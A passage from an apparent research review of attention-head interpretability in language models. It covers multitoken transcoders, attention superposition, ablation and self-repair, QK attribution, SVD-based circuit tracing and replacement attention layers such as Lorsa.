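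The method worked on several toy models, including some with hand-set weights, but the penalty applies only when heads in the same layer connect the same two positions. In the OV-coherent task, the two heads usually attend to different tokens, so the penalty usually does not apply. The method also misses features that span layers.

### What multitoken transcoders found

For language models, the main evidence of attention superposition comes from the multitoken transcoders that Jermyn and colleagues described in April 2025. A multitoken transcoder is a second network trained to imitate one layer of a language model with a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. It has three stages:

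1. An encoder, like that of an SAE, computes how active each feature is at each earlier position. Call this z_f(j).
2. Each feature moves to later positions along its own attention pattern, which is a fixed mix of the original heads' patterns.
3. A decoder adds the feature's direction d_f to the output at the positions where the feature arrives.

Written out, with λ_fh as the weight of head h for feature f,

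output at i = Σ_f [ Σ_j ( Σ_h λ_fh a^h_ij ) z_f(j) ] d_f

The weights λ_fh form the feature's head loading vector, and they can be negative. The transcoder also has an artificial head that attends only to the current position, which lets the transcoder imitate computation that moves no information between positions.

Jermyn and colleagues trained transcoders with 100,000 features on an 18-layer transformer. Many features had clear attention patterns. One attended to surprising items, such as the few 2s in a long list of 1s. Features for induction relied mainly on heads already known to be induction heads, and often had nearly identical loading vectors. Other groups of features with similar loadings dealt with a token's place in its sentence, predicting delimiters, and induction in code.

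To test for superposition, the researchers trained a second version in which each feature could use only one head. This version usually needed 2 to 4 times as many active features (L0) to reach the same reconstruction error. Its features were also harder to interpret, and more of them linked seemingly unrelated tokens. The researchers called this "a moderate update" towards attention superposition.

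Better compression is only indirect evidence that several heads compute a feature together. Suppose three induction heads copy the same content but, on any given text, divide their attention slightly differently among the earlier matches. One mixed feature can reproduce the sum of all three, while the one-head version may need three features. Its L0 (the number of active features) would then be three times as high, even though each head does the complete job alone. A mixed feature can also subtract one head's attention pattern from another's, which a feature limited to one head can't do. The researchers found many features that attend positively to the current token and negatively to the previous one.

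Both versions also assume, as Anthropic's toy model does, that features move along weighted sums of head patterns. The experiment shows that this form fits better than the one-head form, but it doesn't identify any feature that the original model computes in several heads.

The transcoders also do not establish how many features there are. Each feature moves only a single direction of content, so a behaviour such as copying, which moves many kinds of content, splits into many features with similar loadings. Jermyn and colleagues thought that grouping features by their loadings might give many small groups for narrow rules and a few large ones for copying. They instead found a continuous range of group sizes, following a power law.

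They also tested whether a feature should describe both where information moves and what moves. They trained an SAE together with a one-head decoder that moved the SAE's features but had no influence on what those features were. The resulting features were harder to interpret than those of an ordinary transcoder. Reconstruction was mostly comparable or worse, except when very few features were active. The researchers concluded that where information moves and what moves are probably coupled. If so, tracing only the attention pattern or only the copied content through training would miss part of the feature.

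### Features in two layers at once

The same team looked for features shared between layers by training SAEs on value vectors, which hold the content that heads can copy. They chose layers 4 and 10 of the 18-layer model because these had the clearest induction heads. They trained one SAE on each layer and a third on both together. At equal normalised error, the two-layer SAE needed about half as many active features as the two single-layer SAEs combined.

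Jermyn and colleagues regard this as significant evidence that attention features span layers. The explanation may be simpler, because information often stays in the residual stream from one layer to the next. If "this is a first name" is present at both layer 4 and layer 10, the value vectors of both layers can contain it. Two separate SAEs then need one feature each to represent it, while a joint SAE needs only one in total. Using one feature instead of two would halve L0, even if the heads in the two layers used the information for unrelated purposes.

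The way the researchers combined the errors may also have contributed. They added the two single-layer errors and divided by √2, without giving a reason. The result is 1.41 times the average error, which makes the separate SAEs look worse than a plain average would, though the effect on the comparison is unclear. In any case, the experiment concerns what heads could copy, not the attention patterns through which they copy it, because a value vector exists whether or not any head attends to its position.

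### What single heads look like up close

By the end of this work, Anthropic's researchers were more confident that attention superposition exists within and across layers. When Luger and colleagues published HeadVis in May 2026, they still suspected this but had "no confirmed example in a real LLM".

Luger and colleagues would be convinced by a behaviour that makes little sense in any single head but becomes clear when one looks at a few heads together. Another convincing example would be a feature hidden in the weak activity of many heads, each of which looks interpretable when it is strongly active. A group of heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku that computes where to break a line doesn't qualify, because each head's role makes sense on its own, even though the computation they carry out together is complex. Luger and colleagues also doubt whether the existing toy models, including Anthropic's,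 capture anything that happens in real heads.

Polysemantic heads were easier to find. One head in an early layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku had become known for measuring line width. On ordinary text, it turned out to do three things:

- At a line break, it attends to the previous line break, which helps compute the width of the line.
- In a year such as 1776, which the model splits into "1" and "776", it attends from "776" to "1".
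- In a long word such as "interpretability", split into "interpret" and "ability", it attends from the second piece to the first.

The researchers collected the head's queries, keys and outputs for pairs of tokens with strong outputs, and reduced each set to the few directions along which it varied most. The three behaviours formed separate clusters in the queries, the keys and the outputs. But the description of one behaviour was incomplete. When the researchers tried every year in a fixed sentence, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986, which neither the attention plots nor the feature analysis of individual examples had shown.

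The answer-selection head, which picks out the correct option in multiple-choice questions, was not another such case. Its queries, keys and outputs formed one continuous cloud without clusters, and it always copied content from the attended token. The head did this even though it was active in different tasks. None of the texts that activated it most strongly were multiple-choice questions, and it was also active when the model classified sentiment or tracked two speakers in a dialogue, with different features each time.

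Luger and colleagues examined the QK circuit more closely and found that features such as "correct answer" are nearly at right angles to related features in the residual stream, but the answer-selection head's key weights map them to similar directions. The head can therefore treat them as variants of "this is the relevant content". When they ran the same analysis on a feature about years for the line-width head, they found only other features about years. Their best guess is that the answer-selection head has one general behaviour, although they examined only a handful of examples and have no description precise enough to test on all of them.

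An attention head can be polysemantic without superposition, although the two go together in neurons. A neuron in an MLP layer adds a multiple of one fixed direction to the residual stream. If it responds to both French text and prices, the two can be distinguished in later layers only by using the outputs of other neurons. A head's output, however, can vary in many directions. The line-width head could write information about years in one direction and about line breaks in a perpendicular one, and a later layer could read either without using any other head's output. Luger and colleagues have not determined whether the line-width head is polysemantic without superposition.

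Other methods allow units to span more than one head. He, Wang and colleagues (2025) built Lorsa, a replacement attention layer, to extract units that lie within one head or extend over several. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* divides attention weights into components and reports that these usually span several heads.

### How moving shares mislead a head-by-head search

Even modest sharing between heads can produce a false account of how a feature developed. Suppose heads A and B both contribute to a feature whose total strength stays at 1 throughout training, and a researcher counts a head as carrying the feature if its share is at least 0.6. Whenever both shares are below 0.6, the researcher will conclude that no head carries the feature, even though its total strength hasn't changed.

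| Checkpoint | Head A | Head B | Total | Heads reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.0 | A |
| Middle | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | None |
| Late | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 | B |

The layer's contribution never changed, but by the search's threshold the feature formed in head A, disappeared, and formed again in head B. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 would remove the gap, but head B would still appear to have joined head A and then replaced it. The total across heads is needed to see that nothing formed or disappeared.

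Gradient descent allows the division of a feature between two heads to drift. If both heads attend to the same positions and write the feature in the same direction, the loss depends on the sum of their contributions, not on each head's share. An update that reduces head A's contribution and increases head B's by the same amount leaves the loss unchanged, so the gradient would not reverse it. Small random differences between training batches could then shift the shares over thousands of steps. Weight decay, or the heads' other functions, might favour one of them.

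Nobody has shown that this accounts for the turnover of heads in real models. Tigges and colleagues saw one head stop moving names while the model continued to solve the task. The remaining heads might have increased their shares, or another head might have learned to replace it. They also found that circuits in larger models tend to contain more components, so a feature can shift among more of them.

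Adding up the heads' contributions requires knowing the feature's direction d at each checkpoint. If training rotates that direction, the contributions measured along a fixed d will decline even if the feature is as strong as before. A polysemantic head poses the opposite problem, because its overall selectivity or ablation effect can stay constant while one of its functions replaces another.

### Why ablation can miss an important head

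Ablation doesn't avoid these problems, partly because later layers react to the damage. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) names this reaction after the mythical monster that grew new heads when one was cut off. The paper studies a model with 7 billion parameters on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played.

They measured the importance of each layer in two ways. The direct effect is how much a layer's output raises the logit of the predicted token, ignoring what later layers do with that output. The total effect is how much the logit falls when they replace the layer's output with its output on other prompts and let the later layers respond. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large, since replacing the output also deprives later layers of information.

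Two reactions explained the difference. When the researchers ablated attention layer 18, for example, attention layer 20 contributed much more. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the leading token, also lowered it less when the ablated layer was no longer raising it. In the middle layers, the two reactions together restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit. By layer 23 of 32, almost all the compensation came from the MLPs.

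McGrath and colleagues ablated whole attention layers, so their results say little about individual heads. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested heads one at a time on general text and in several families of models. They defined self-repair as

self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct logit, and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair on average, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the repair was larger than the head's direct contribution, so ablating the head raised the correct logit.

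Some of this repair happens without other parts taking over. Before a model computes its logits, it divides the residual stream by a number proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head often shortens the stream, so the model divides by a smaller number and amplifies everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this accounts for perhaps 30 per cent of self-repair. How often the amplification occurs depends on the method of ablation. They examined the tokens on which one head in Pythia-160M had its largest direct effect. Setting the head's output to zero caused amplification on all of these tokens, while substituting its output from another text caused it on about 91 per cent.

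Layer 20 contributed more after layer 18 was ablated than it did in the intact model. Such compensation can be mistaken for shared work, so an ablation can't show how the intact model divides a feature among its heads.

Ablation effects are hard to compare across checkpoints because the amount of compensation may change during training. Suppose a head directly adds 1.0 to the correct logit at two checkpoints. At the earlier checkpoint, later layers don't compensate when the head is ablated, so the logit falls by 1.0. At the later checkpoint, they restore 70 per cent of the loss, so it falls by only 0.3. A plot would show the ablation effect shrinking by 70 per cent even though the head's direct contribution stayed the same.

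Researchers have mostly measured self-repair in finished models, but there is evidence that the way layers respond to each other changes during training. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that in five of seven model families, each layer's output tends to reverse part of the previous layer's. In OLMo 7B, they found no consistent sign of this after 5 per cent of training. The reversal appeared in the middle layers by 21 per cent, then strengthened and spread to more layers.

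Their interventions on finished models also showed that a layer adjusts its correction to the strength of the previous layer's output. Removing part of that output should therefore also reduce the correction, which would hide some of the damage. If so, ablations early and late in OLMo's training measure different things. Patrawala and colleagues studied corrections in normal processing and did not track self-repair across checkpoints, so the size of the difference is unknown.

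Measuring each head's direct effect at every checkpoint, along with its ablation effect, would reveal some of these cases. If a head's ablation effect falls while its direct effect holds steady, it has probably gained a backup. This works best for heads that affect the output directly. A previous-token head works mainly through later heads that use the information it writes, so its direct effect can be close to zero even when induction depends on it.

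## Explaining an attention pattern by pairs of features

Measuring a head's contribution to a feature shows how much the head matters, but not why it attended to one token instead of another. An attention score is a single number that many different properties of the two tokens could have produced. Kamath and colleagues use a method called QK attribution to split the score into parts that a person can name. The method describes the residual stream at each position as a sum of features, then calculates how much each pair of features, one from each position, adds to the score.

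### From one score to a table of pairs

An SAE trained on the residual stream rewrites the vector at position i as

x_i = Σ_a z_a(i) f_a + b + e_i

Here f_a is the direction of feature a, z_a(i) is how active the feature is at position i, b is a constant bias, and e_i is the error, meaning whatever the SAE fails to reproduce. The vector at position j has the same form. Putting both into the formula for the score, x_i W_QK x_jᵀ / √d_head, and multiplying out gives

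s_ij = Σ_a Σ_c z_a(i) z_c(j) G_ac + bias terms + error terms

with G_ac = f_a W_QK f_cᵀ / √d_head

*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) sets out the same expansion without the error terms. The number G_ac depends only on the head's weights and the two feature directions, so researchers can compute it once for each head. The text affects the score only through the activations z. Most models normalise the residual stream before attention, and for these researchers must first adjust the feature directions using a linear approximation of the normalisation.

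One of Kamath and colleagues' prompts mentions visiting "Aunt Mary Sue" and breaks off after a second "Aunt Mary". Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sue". Two kinds of feature pairs helped the relevant heads attend from the second "Mary" to "Sue". One paired "Mary" with "token after Mary", and the other paired "name of an aunt or uncle" with itself. The numbers in this table are invented, but they follow the same arrangement.

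| | Key: "token after Mary", activation 2 | Key: "name of an aunt or uncle", activation 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Query: "Mary", activation 3 | 3 × 2 × 0.5 = 3.0 | 3 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.3 |
| Query: "name of an aunt or uncle", activation 2 | 2 × 2 × (−0.1) = −0.4 | 2 × 1 × 0.8 = 1.6 |

The score is 4.5 without the bias and error terms. Deleting "token after Mary" from the key removes the left-hand column and lowers the score to 1.9. Kamath and colleagues found that the cross terms were weak, so the head was making two separate matches. They also found other interactions, including one between the query-side bias and general features for names. Because the bias is the same in every text, that term raises these heads' scores for names, whatever token they attend from.

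Suppose that the only other position has a score of 2.0. The weight on "Sue" is then 0.92, and deleting the feature lowers it to 0.48. If the other position had a score of −2.0, the same deletion would barely change the weight, from 0.998 to 0.98. So the table explains the score but not the attention weight, which depends on the difference between two positions j and m:

s_ij − s_im = Σ_a Σ_c z_a(i) [z_c(j) − z_c(m)] G_ac + bias and error terms

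To explain why a head attends more to one position than another, a researcher has to compare the two positions' lists, because a key feature that is equally active at both adds nothing to the difference in their attention scores, however large its term is in either list. The same is true of the key-side bias, if one ignores normalisation. Kamath and colleagues still make this comparison by hand.

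The number of terms is another practical difficulty. With 50 features active at each position, a single score has 2,500 terms, one for each pair of features. Researchers hope that only a few of them are large. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) offers a little evidence for this, using features from a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE. It first splits queries and keys into an average part and a part specific to the token. Combining the average query with the specific keys shows which tokens a head favours regardless of the query. In the example text, one pair of features then interacted much more strongly than any other.

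### Which heads carry the information

An explanation of a head's attention is useful only if that head affected the behaviour in question. Researchers look for such effects with attribution graphs, in which the nodes are features active on a prompt and each edge measures how much one feature influenced a later one. To keep these influences linear, they usually hold the attention patterns fixed. This was still common in 2026, when *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* and *DifFRACT* both treated attention as a constant. *DifFRACT*, which traces circuits in an image generator, calls explaining the attention weights "a separate, harder problem".

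Such a graph can show that information moved from one token to another, but it sums over all the heads that could have moved it. Kamath and colleagues therefore calculate how much each head carries. For a source feature s at position j and a target feature t at position i in the next layer, the loading of head h is

z_s(j) z_t(i) · (f_s W_OV f_tᵀ) · a_ij

where W_OV and the attention weight a_ij belong to head h. The middle factor measures how well the head's OV circuit turns the source feature into the target feature. If both activations are 1, a head with an attention weight of 0.9 and a middle factor of 0.5 has a loading of 0.45. A head with a weight of 0.1 and a factor of 2 has a loading of 0.2, so it also carries a good part of the edge, although its attention plot would look unremarkable.

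This formula works only across one layer. When features are several layers apart, information can pass through a head at each layer or skip that layer by staying in the residual stream. With 12 heads per layer, there are 13 options at each layer and 13⁵, or about 370,000, paths through five layers. Kamath and colleagues avoid this problem by placing features at every layer, so that every edge is one layer long. They call this "checkpointing", which is unrelated to the checkpoints saved during training.

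The researchers tried three ways of extracting features. Multitoken transcoders and SAEs trained on the output of each attention layer both accumulated errors from layer to layer until the errors dominated the graph. The researchers therefore chose SAEs trained on the residual stream at each layer. With these SAEs, however, influences through the MLP layers are no longer linear, so the graph may describe the model only very close to the prompt in question.

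### What the pairs showed in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the older kind of graph had an edge from "Sally" directly to the prediction "Sally". This edge was traced through head loadings to a small set of heads. Two interactions raised these heads' attention scores, one for any name and the other for the names of aunts and uncles. The intervention that stopped the model repeating "Sally" tested the second interaction by removing the "name of an aunt or uncle" features only where the heads' QK circuits read them. It did not change the content the heads copied.

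Kamath and colleagues had to steer 3 to 10 per cent of the model's heads. They suspect they needed so many because of the hydra effect, in which other heads take over from the ones being steered. When they froze the patterns of the heads they weren't steering, they needed to steer fewer than half as many. The attributions therefore explain the heads that were active, but not which others would have taken over.

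The other half of the circuit fit the textbook account less closely. Heads at "Sally" attended one position back to "Aunt", as previous-token heads do, but their scores came mostly from "first name" features in the query and "title preceding a name" features in the key, which also respond to words such as "Mr". So on this prompt, the heads seem to match a name with its title instead of simply attending one position back.

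The attributions can't settle this, because Kamath and colleagues left position out of the analysis. Position probably matters here, since in a text with several titled names, a first name should attend to the nearest title. Features taken from the residual stream also can't represent the positional information that rotary embeddings add.

For the multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the important key-side features represented "correct answer". They interacted with the query-side bias and with query-side features representing that the model was about to answer such a question. The heads therefore tend to attend to correct answers regardless of the query, and do so more strongly when the model has to choose an option. Kamath and colleagues weakened the "correct answer" features on the tokens of option B, and in further runs also added them to the tokens of A or C.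 They report that these experiments confirmed the mechanism.

An earlier step in the computation must have marked 1945 as correct. The graph pointed to features for 1945 as the year the war ended and features for the end of the war in the question. Kamath and colleagues could not trace the computation further because the inputs from other tokens were hidden in the error terms. The analysis therefore explains how the model finds the option marked as correct, but only partly explains how it decides which option to mark.

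A French prompt asking for the opposite of "petit" (small) gave a clearer result. The heads that turned "small" into "large" had "opposite" features on the query side. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model became much less likely to predict a word for "large" and began to predict near-synonyms of "petit", such as "peu" and "faible". Suppressing "adjective" features on the key side had a similar but smaller effect.

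The result that depends most on head loadings comes from asking the model whether a banana is yellow. The model answers "Yes", or "No" if the prompt has "red" in place of "yellow". In both cases, information from "banana" reached the colour word, but different heads carried it. This difference in heads, rather than the features involved, explained the different answers. Kamath and colleagues found no clear evidence that the model worked out the banana's colour and then compared it with the colour given, as they had expected.

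One set of heads, called concordance heads, carried the information when the colour was right, and another set, called discordance heads, carried it when the colour was wrong. The pair "yellow" and "banana" raised the concordance heads' scores and lowered the discordance heads' scores, while "red" and "banana" did the reverse. At the colour word, the concordance heads then wrote "plausible property", which led to the answer "Yes", and the discordance heads wrote "discordant statement", which led to "No".

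To test this, the researchers strengthened a "red" feature and weakened a "yellow" one in these heads' queries on the prompt that said yellow. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed to "No". Scaling the output of just one of these heads could also flip the answer. Turning "No" into "Yes" through the concordance heads took stronger steering than turning "Yes" into "No" through the discordance heads. Kamath and colleagues suggest that several concordance heads may each check a different aspect of a statement, while a single clear mismatch is enough to reject it.

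The same heads distinguished "18+5=23" from "18+6=23". At "23", a feature for numbers five apart raised the concordance heads' attention to the 5. The effects reversed when the 5 was replaced with a 6. The model may therefore check a sum by recognising a regularity instead of adding.

The distinction also has some support that does not depend on the SAE. The eigenvalues of W_QK tended to be positive in the concordance heads, which tends to give similar vectors high scores, and negative in the discordance heads, which tends to give them low scores. This makes it less likely that the researchers read the difference into the features' labels. They do not yet know how many kinds of property these heads can check.

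### A rhyme and an odd one out

All of these cases began with a chosen prompt. Luger and colleagues instead started with a head, looked at where it attends in ordinary text, and used QK attribution to study that attention. One induction head in Claude 3.5 Haiku attended from "gleam", at the end of a line of verse, to the line break after "dream". Literal induction can't explain this, because "gleam" had not occurred earlier in the text.

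The strongest pair was a query feature for an "-ea" sound at the end of a line and a key feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. The OV circuit then copied the line break, just as a literal induction head copies a token. Only the QK circuit differed, matching on sound instead of spelling. In other cases, induction heads matched words with their translations or antonyms, or the first item of one list with the first item of another.

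The usual induction score requires an exact copy, so a head could learn to match on rhyme without changing the score that researchers plot across checkpoints.

Another head, in the middle layers, was much harder to interpret. It attended between places, people and teams, but from "Madrid" it attended to Messi, who never played for Real Madrid, instead of Modrić, who did. Luger and colleagues suspected that the head attends to whatever does not belong, so they generated 185 sentences of the form "… are all cities in …", each listing four cities from the named country and one from elsewhere. In 98 per cent of them, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the others, compared with the 20 per cent expected by chance.

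The researchers found the reason in the head's queries and keys. After they subtracted the averages, a country's query had a mean cosine similarity of −0.47 with the keys of its own cities and +0.01 with the keys of cities in other countries. A country and its own cities are slightly similar in the residual stream (+0.17), so the head's weights reverse the relation. The researchers call this same-set suppression.

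It also shows why scores need to be compared across positions. These similarities suggest that the foreign city gets the most attention because the head's weights lower the scores of the other four cities, not because its own score is particularly high. A list of feature pairs for the foreign city alone could easily miss the negative terms at the other cities that cause the pattern.

Even with the mechanism known, the head's behaviour on ordinary text was hard to interpret. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in a phrase about having a laugh. The strongest feature pair was "Ivory Coast" in the query and "Zambian" in the key. An earlier head had attended from "a" to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian charity, and written Zambian features into the residual stream at "a". The later head was responding to the mismatch between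 those features and "Ivory Coast", although the word "a" has nothing to do with Zambia.

When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. With the other 51 African countries, the median was 0.27. That is well above 0.08, as the mechanism predicts, but far below 0.87, so something besides the mismatch must make the head respond to Ivory Coast in particular. Many of the head's other examples did not fit the pattern clearly, and some had nothing to do with places. Luger and colleagues regard same-set suppression as part of what the head does with places.

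Such cases show that explaining one example is different from predicting the next. Attributions on single examples had also failed to reveal the line-width head's cut-off at 1986. Luger and colleagues found both the cut-off and the 98 per cent result by running the model on controlled sentences. QK attribution is probably best used to suggest a rule, which then has to be tested on new text.

### Learning the pairs or specifying them

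QK attribution uses features from an SAE that was trained without the head. These features may divide the residual stream in ways that do not suit the head's QK circuit. In that case, one simple match would be spread over many pairs of features. QK diagonalization, which Jermyn and colleagues were developing in April 2025, instead learns the features from the head's own queries and keys.

One encoder turns each query into a list of activations, and a second does the same for each key. Feature r in the query list can interact only with feature r in the key list, so the double sum becomes a single one:

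a_ij ≈ softmax over j of Σ_r y_r(i) w_r(j)

Here y_r(i) and w_r(j) are the activations of feature r on the query and key sides. Training compares the result with the head's real attention pattern after the softmax, and penalises having many active features. The method is therefore trained to reproduce the competition between positions, which QK attribution leaves out.

With these rank-one features, which have a single number on each side, the team struggled to bring the normalised error down to about 0.25 while keeping the number of active features well below d_head. d_head is the natural comparison because the dot product of a query and key is already a sum of d_head products, one for each entry, so a decomposition that needs that many features is no simpler than the dot product itself.

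About 1,000 features accounted for almost all of the attention pattern, and all of them were for induction. Many were easy to interpret and handled more than repeated tokens, for example induction on surnames or on words for directions in space. The other features were mostly inactive when the team trained on a single head. When the team trained on a whole layer, about half of them added to the attention scores and half subtracted, with no net effect. Adding more features didn't help.

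Jermyn and colleagues suspected that a reasonable number of rank-one features may be unable to reproduce attention patterns, though a fault in the training set-up could also have caused the failure. They then turned to features with several dimensions on each side.

Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, avoid training by having a researcher name the feature first. They collect queries together with two kinds of keys, some that match the query in the chosen property and some that don't, while holding everything else constant. They then subtract the two averages:

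ΔC = average of q kᵀ over matching keys − average of q kᵀ over non-matching keys

Suppose queries and keys each have two entries. The first is +1 or −1 depending on category. The second is unrelated to category, and the product of its query and key values averages 0.3. The average matrix for matching pairs then has 1 and 0.3 on the diagonal, and the one for non-matching pairs has −1 and 0.3. Their difference, ΔC, has 2 and 0, so only the category remains. In a real head, the singular value decomposition (SVD) of ΔC shows how many dimensions the property takes up and which directions in the queries and keys carry it.

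The team first tested the method on single trained heads that had to match two known properties. The method recovered the correct number of dimensions when the two properties together needed fewer dimensions than the head had. When they needed more, the head compressed them into shared dimensions and the method could not separate them. This kind of superposition occurs within one head's QK circuit and is different from a feature being spread over several heads.

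Lee and colleagues then applied the method to Llama 3.1-8B, an open language model. Some of its heads attend to the items in a list that belong to a requested category, such as fruits. Each of the five categories needed only one dimension. When they exchanged the category parts of two keys, much, but not all, of the attention moved from one item to the other. A random exchange of the same size had far less effect.

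In a second task, the model read that nine objects were in nine boxes and had to say which box held one of them. Some heads matched the object to its box both by the order in which the pairs appeared, which took up 2 or 3 dimensions, and by the object's identity, which took up 9 or 10. Exchanging either part moved some of the attention, and exchanging both moved most of it. The researchers also split the query into these two parts and a remainder, which let them plot how much of each score the two properties left unexplained. However, where the two parts overlap, this method attributes the shared portion to whichever part is removed first.

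Having this remainder is an advantage over methods that always return a list of plausible features. The weakness is that a researcher has to know which features to look for, and nobody would have tested the "Ivory" head for Zambian features on the word "a".

### Low-dimensional signals between heads

A head's weight matrix also contains directions of its own, which require neither training nor a chosen property. Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, applied an SVD to the QK matrix. This writes the score, before scaling, as

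Σ_k (x_i · u_k) σ_k (v_k · x_j)

Each term compares one direction u_k at the reading position with one direction v_k at the other position, and σ_k is the term's fixed strength. In GPT-2 small, every head has 64 such terms. When a head put more than half of its attention on one token, Franco and Crovella could usually account for the score with fewer than 20 terms, and often with 2 or 3. A previous-token head relied mainly on one term, while a head that detects repeated tokens used many, as expected if it has to compare whole words.

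The rule for choosing the terms makes the result look somewhat simpler than it is. It discards the largest set of terms whose sum is zero or less. If the terms are 5, 3, 1, 1, −1 and −2, the rule keeps 5 and 3 and discards the other four, which add up to −1. The discarded terms cancel for this pair of positions, but they may not cancel at a rival position, where they could affect the competition for attention.

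Franco and Crovella used the remaining directions to find which earlier heads had written the information that a later head matched on. They tested this on the "Mary and John" task that Tigges and colleagues also used. Most earlier heads contribute a little to any later score, so known connections were hard to pick out when looking at everything those heads had written. Restricting the search to a few directions made the connections clearer. In a filtered version of the trace, 52 per cent of the heads belonged to the circuit that earlier researchers had found, and the trace included 69 per cent of that circuit. Removing the signal on a single connection usually made the model worse at the task, and strengthening it usually helped.

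It isn't obvious that these directions should correspond to features. The directions in an SVD are at right angles to each other, but a model usually has more features than dimensions, so its features can't all be at right angles. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, studied a small model in which they could observe both the features and the singular directions. The features that the head needed came to align with its singular directions and moved to right angles with the other features.

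They also followed this alignment during training. With four pairs of features to match, it emerged one pair at a time, starting with the pair that mattered most. The head's directions seemed to move before the features did. If the same happens in language models, a QK circuit helps to shape features as well as learning to use existing ones. The experiment can't show that it does, because the training target specified which pairs the head should attend to, whereas a language model has to learn this from its predictions.

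*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) improves the tracing method and addresses two of the limits of QK attribution. The new version, ACC++, treats each combination of an earlier component and a singular direction as a possible signal. It ranks the signals by their effect on the attention weight and removes them one by one until the weight falls below a threshold. A signal that raises all the scores equally leaves the weight unchanged, so its measured effect is zero. ACC++ also accounts for position by applying rotary embeddings to the token vectors before comparing them.

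The resulting circuits were much smaller than those from the previous version. On the "Mary and John" task, the average number of connections fell from 7,086 to 215 in Gemma-2 2B and from 639 to 154 in GPT-2 small. Franco and colleagues had a language model describe each signal from the texts where it was strongest. They counted a signal as interpretable if its description passed a second test more often on such texts than on random ones. By this fairly lenient standard, 63 per cent of the signals were interpretable in GPT-2 small, 50 per cent in Pythia-160M and 31 per cent in Gemma-2 2B.

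ACC++ can identify a feedforward layer as the source of a signal, but it does not trace what caused that layer to produce it. The threshold at which removal stops is a rule of thumb.

ACC++ traces each prompt separately, so Franco and colleagues could compare why a head behaves the same way on different prompts. In GPT-2 small, one name-mover head attends to the correct name whether that name comes first or second in the opening pair of names. When it comes second, as in "Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four earlier heads mark "Kelly" as the second item of a pair, and the name-mover head attends to "Kelly" because of that mark. When the correct name comes first, the head relies on more general cues about parallel structure. In Pythia-160M, the circuits varied more with the wording of the prompt than with the order of the names.

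A single head can thus produce the same pattern from different features on different prompts. The features behind a pattern could also change between two checkpoints while the head kept attending to the correct name, and neither the head's selectivity nor a plot of its attention would show the change.

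## Replacing an attention layer with simpler units

Tracing a head prompt by prompt can show that it attends to the same place for several reasons, but the explanation is still in terms of heads. If heads are the wrong units, researchers can instead train a second attention layer, with many more and much simpler heads, to produce the same output as the original, and then study the new layer's units. *Circuit Tracing* uses the term "replacement model" for a model in which more interpretable components stand in for some of the original parts, in its case the MLP layers. Attention is harder to imitate this way because each unit needs a rule for where to read as well as what to copy.

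### Anthropic's attention replacement layer

Jermyn and colleagues began their work on attention with this strategy, hoping that it would answer most of their six questions at once. Their replacement layer received the same inputs as the original layer, and they trained it to reduce the squared error between the two outputs. They also added a penalty for each head, to make the heads simple:

penalty = (‖W_QK‖\* × ‖W_OV‖\*)^β, with β between 1/2 and 1

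The nuclear norm, ‖W‖\*, is the sum of a matrix's singular values. Penalising it favours low-rank matrices, which respond to few directions in the residual stream. The norm takes a lot of compute to calculate, but when a matrix is stored as a product of two factors, such as W_Q and W_K, penalising the squared entries of the factors has the same effect.

The exponent β determines whether the layer splits a behaviour between heads or keeps it in one. Suppose β = 0.75 and two unrelated skip-trigrams each need one singular value of 1 in the QK circuit and one in the OV circuit. In separate heads, each adds 1 to the penalty, for a total of 2. In a single head, both norms are 2, so the penalty is 4^0.75, or about 2.83. Separate heads have the lower penalty for any β above 1/2.

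The penalty favours one large head for induction and many small heads for skip-trigrams, as the team wanted. Suppose an induction head matches 10 kinds of token and copies 10 kinds of content, and any match can occur with any content. With β = 0.75, the penalty for one head is (10 × 10)^0.75, or about 32. Rank-one heads would need one head for each combination, for a total penalty of 100. The single head has the lower penalty for any β below 1.

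The trained layers contained heads for particular skip-trigrams and heads that seemed to perform induction, but the results were always somewhat messy. Jermyn and colleagues think this was most likely because they had not optimised the training well. Scaling to large numbers of heads was difficult, and they had many possible loss functions and settings but no clear measure for comparing them. They still think the approach could probably work, though not easily, but they turned to simpler experiments that each addressed one part of the problem.

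### How Lorsa works

He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, made the units simple by design instead of by penalty. In their Low-Rank Sparse Attention (Lorsa), every unit reads one number from each position and writes along one direction. The activation of unit h at position i is

z_h(i) = Σ_j a^h_ij (w_h · x_j)

Here x_j is the layer's input at position j, the vector w_h determines what the unit reads from it, and a^h_ij is the unit's own attention weight, calculated from queries and keys in the usual way. At each position, only the K units with the largest activations remain active. The layer's output is the sum of their activations, each multiplied by the unit's output direction. This selection already makes the layer sparse, so the training loss is only the squared error against the original layer's output.

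The QK side has more than one dimension. When He and colleagues gave the queries and keys fewer dimensions than the original heads had, performance fell sharply, so they kept the full dimension and saved parameters by having each group of units share one set of query and key weights.

| | Pythia-160M | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original heads per layer | 12 | 32 |
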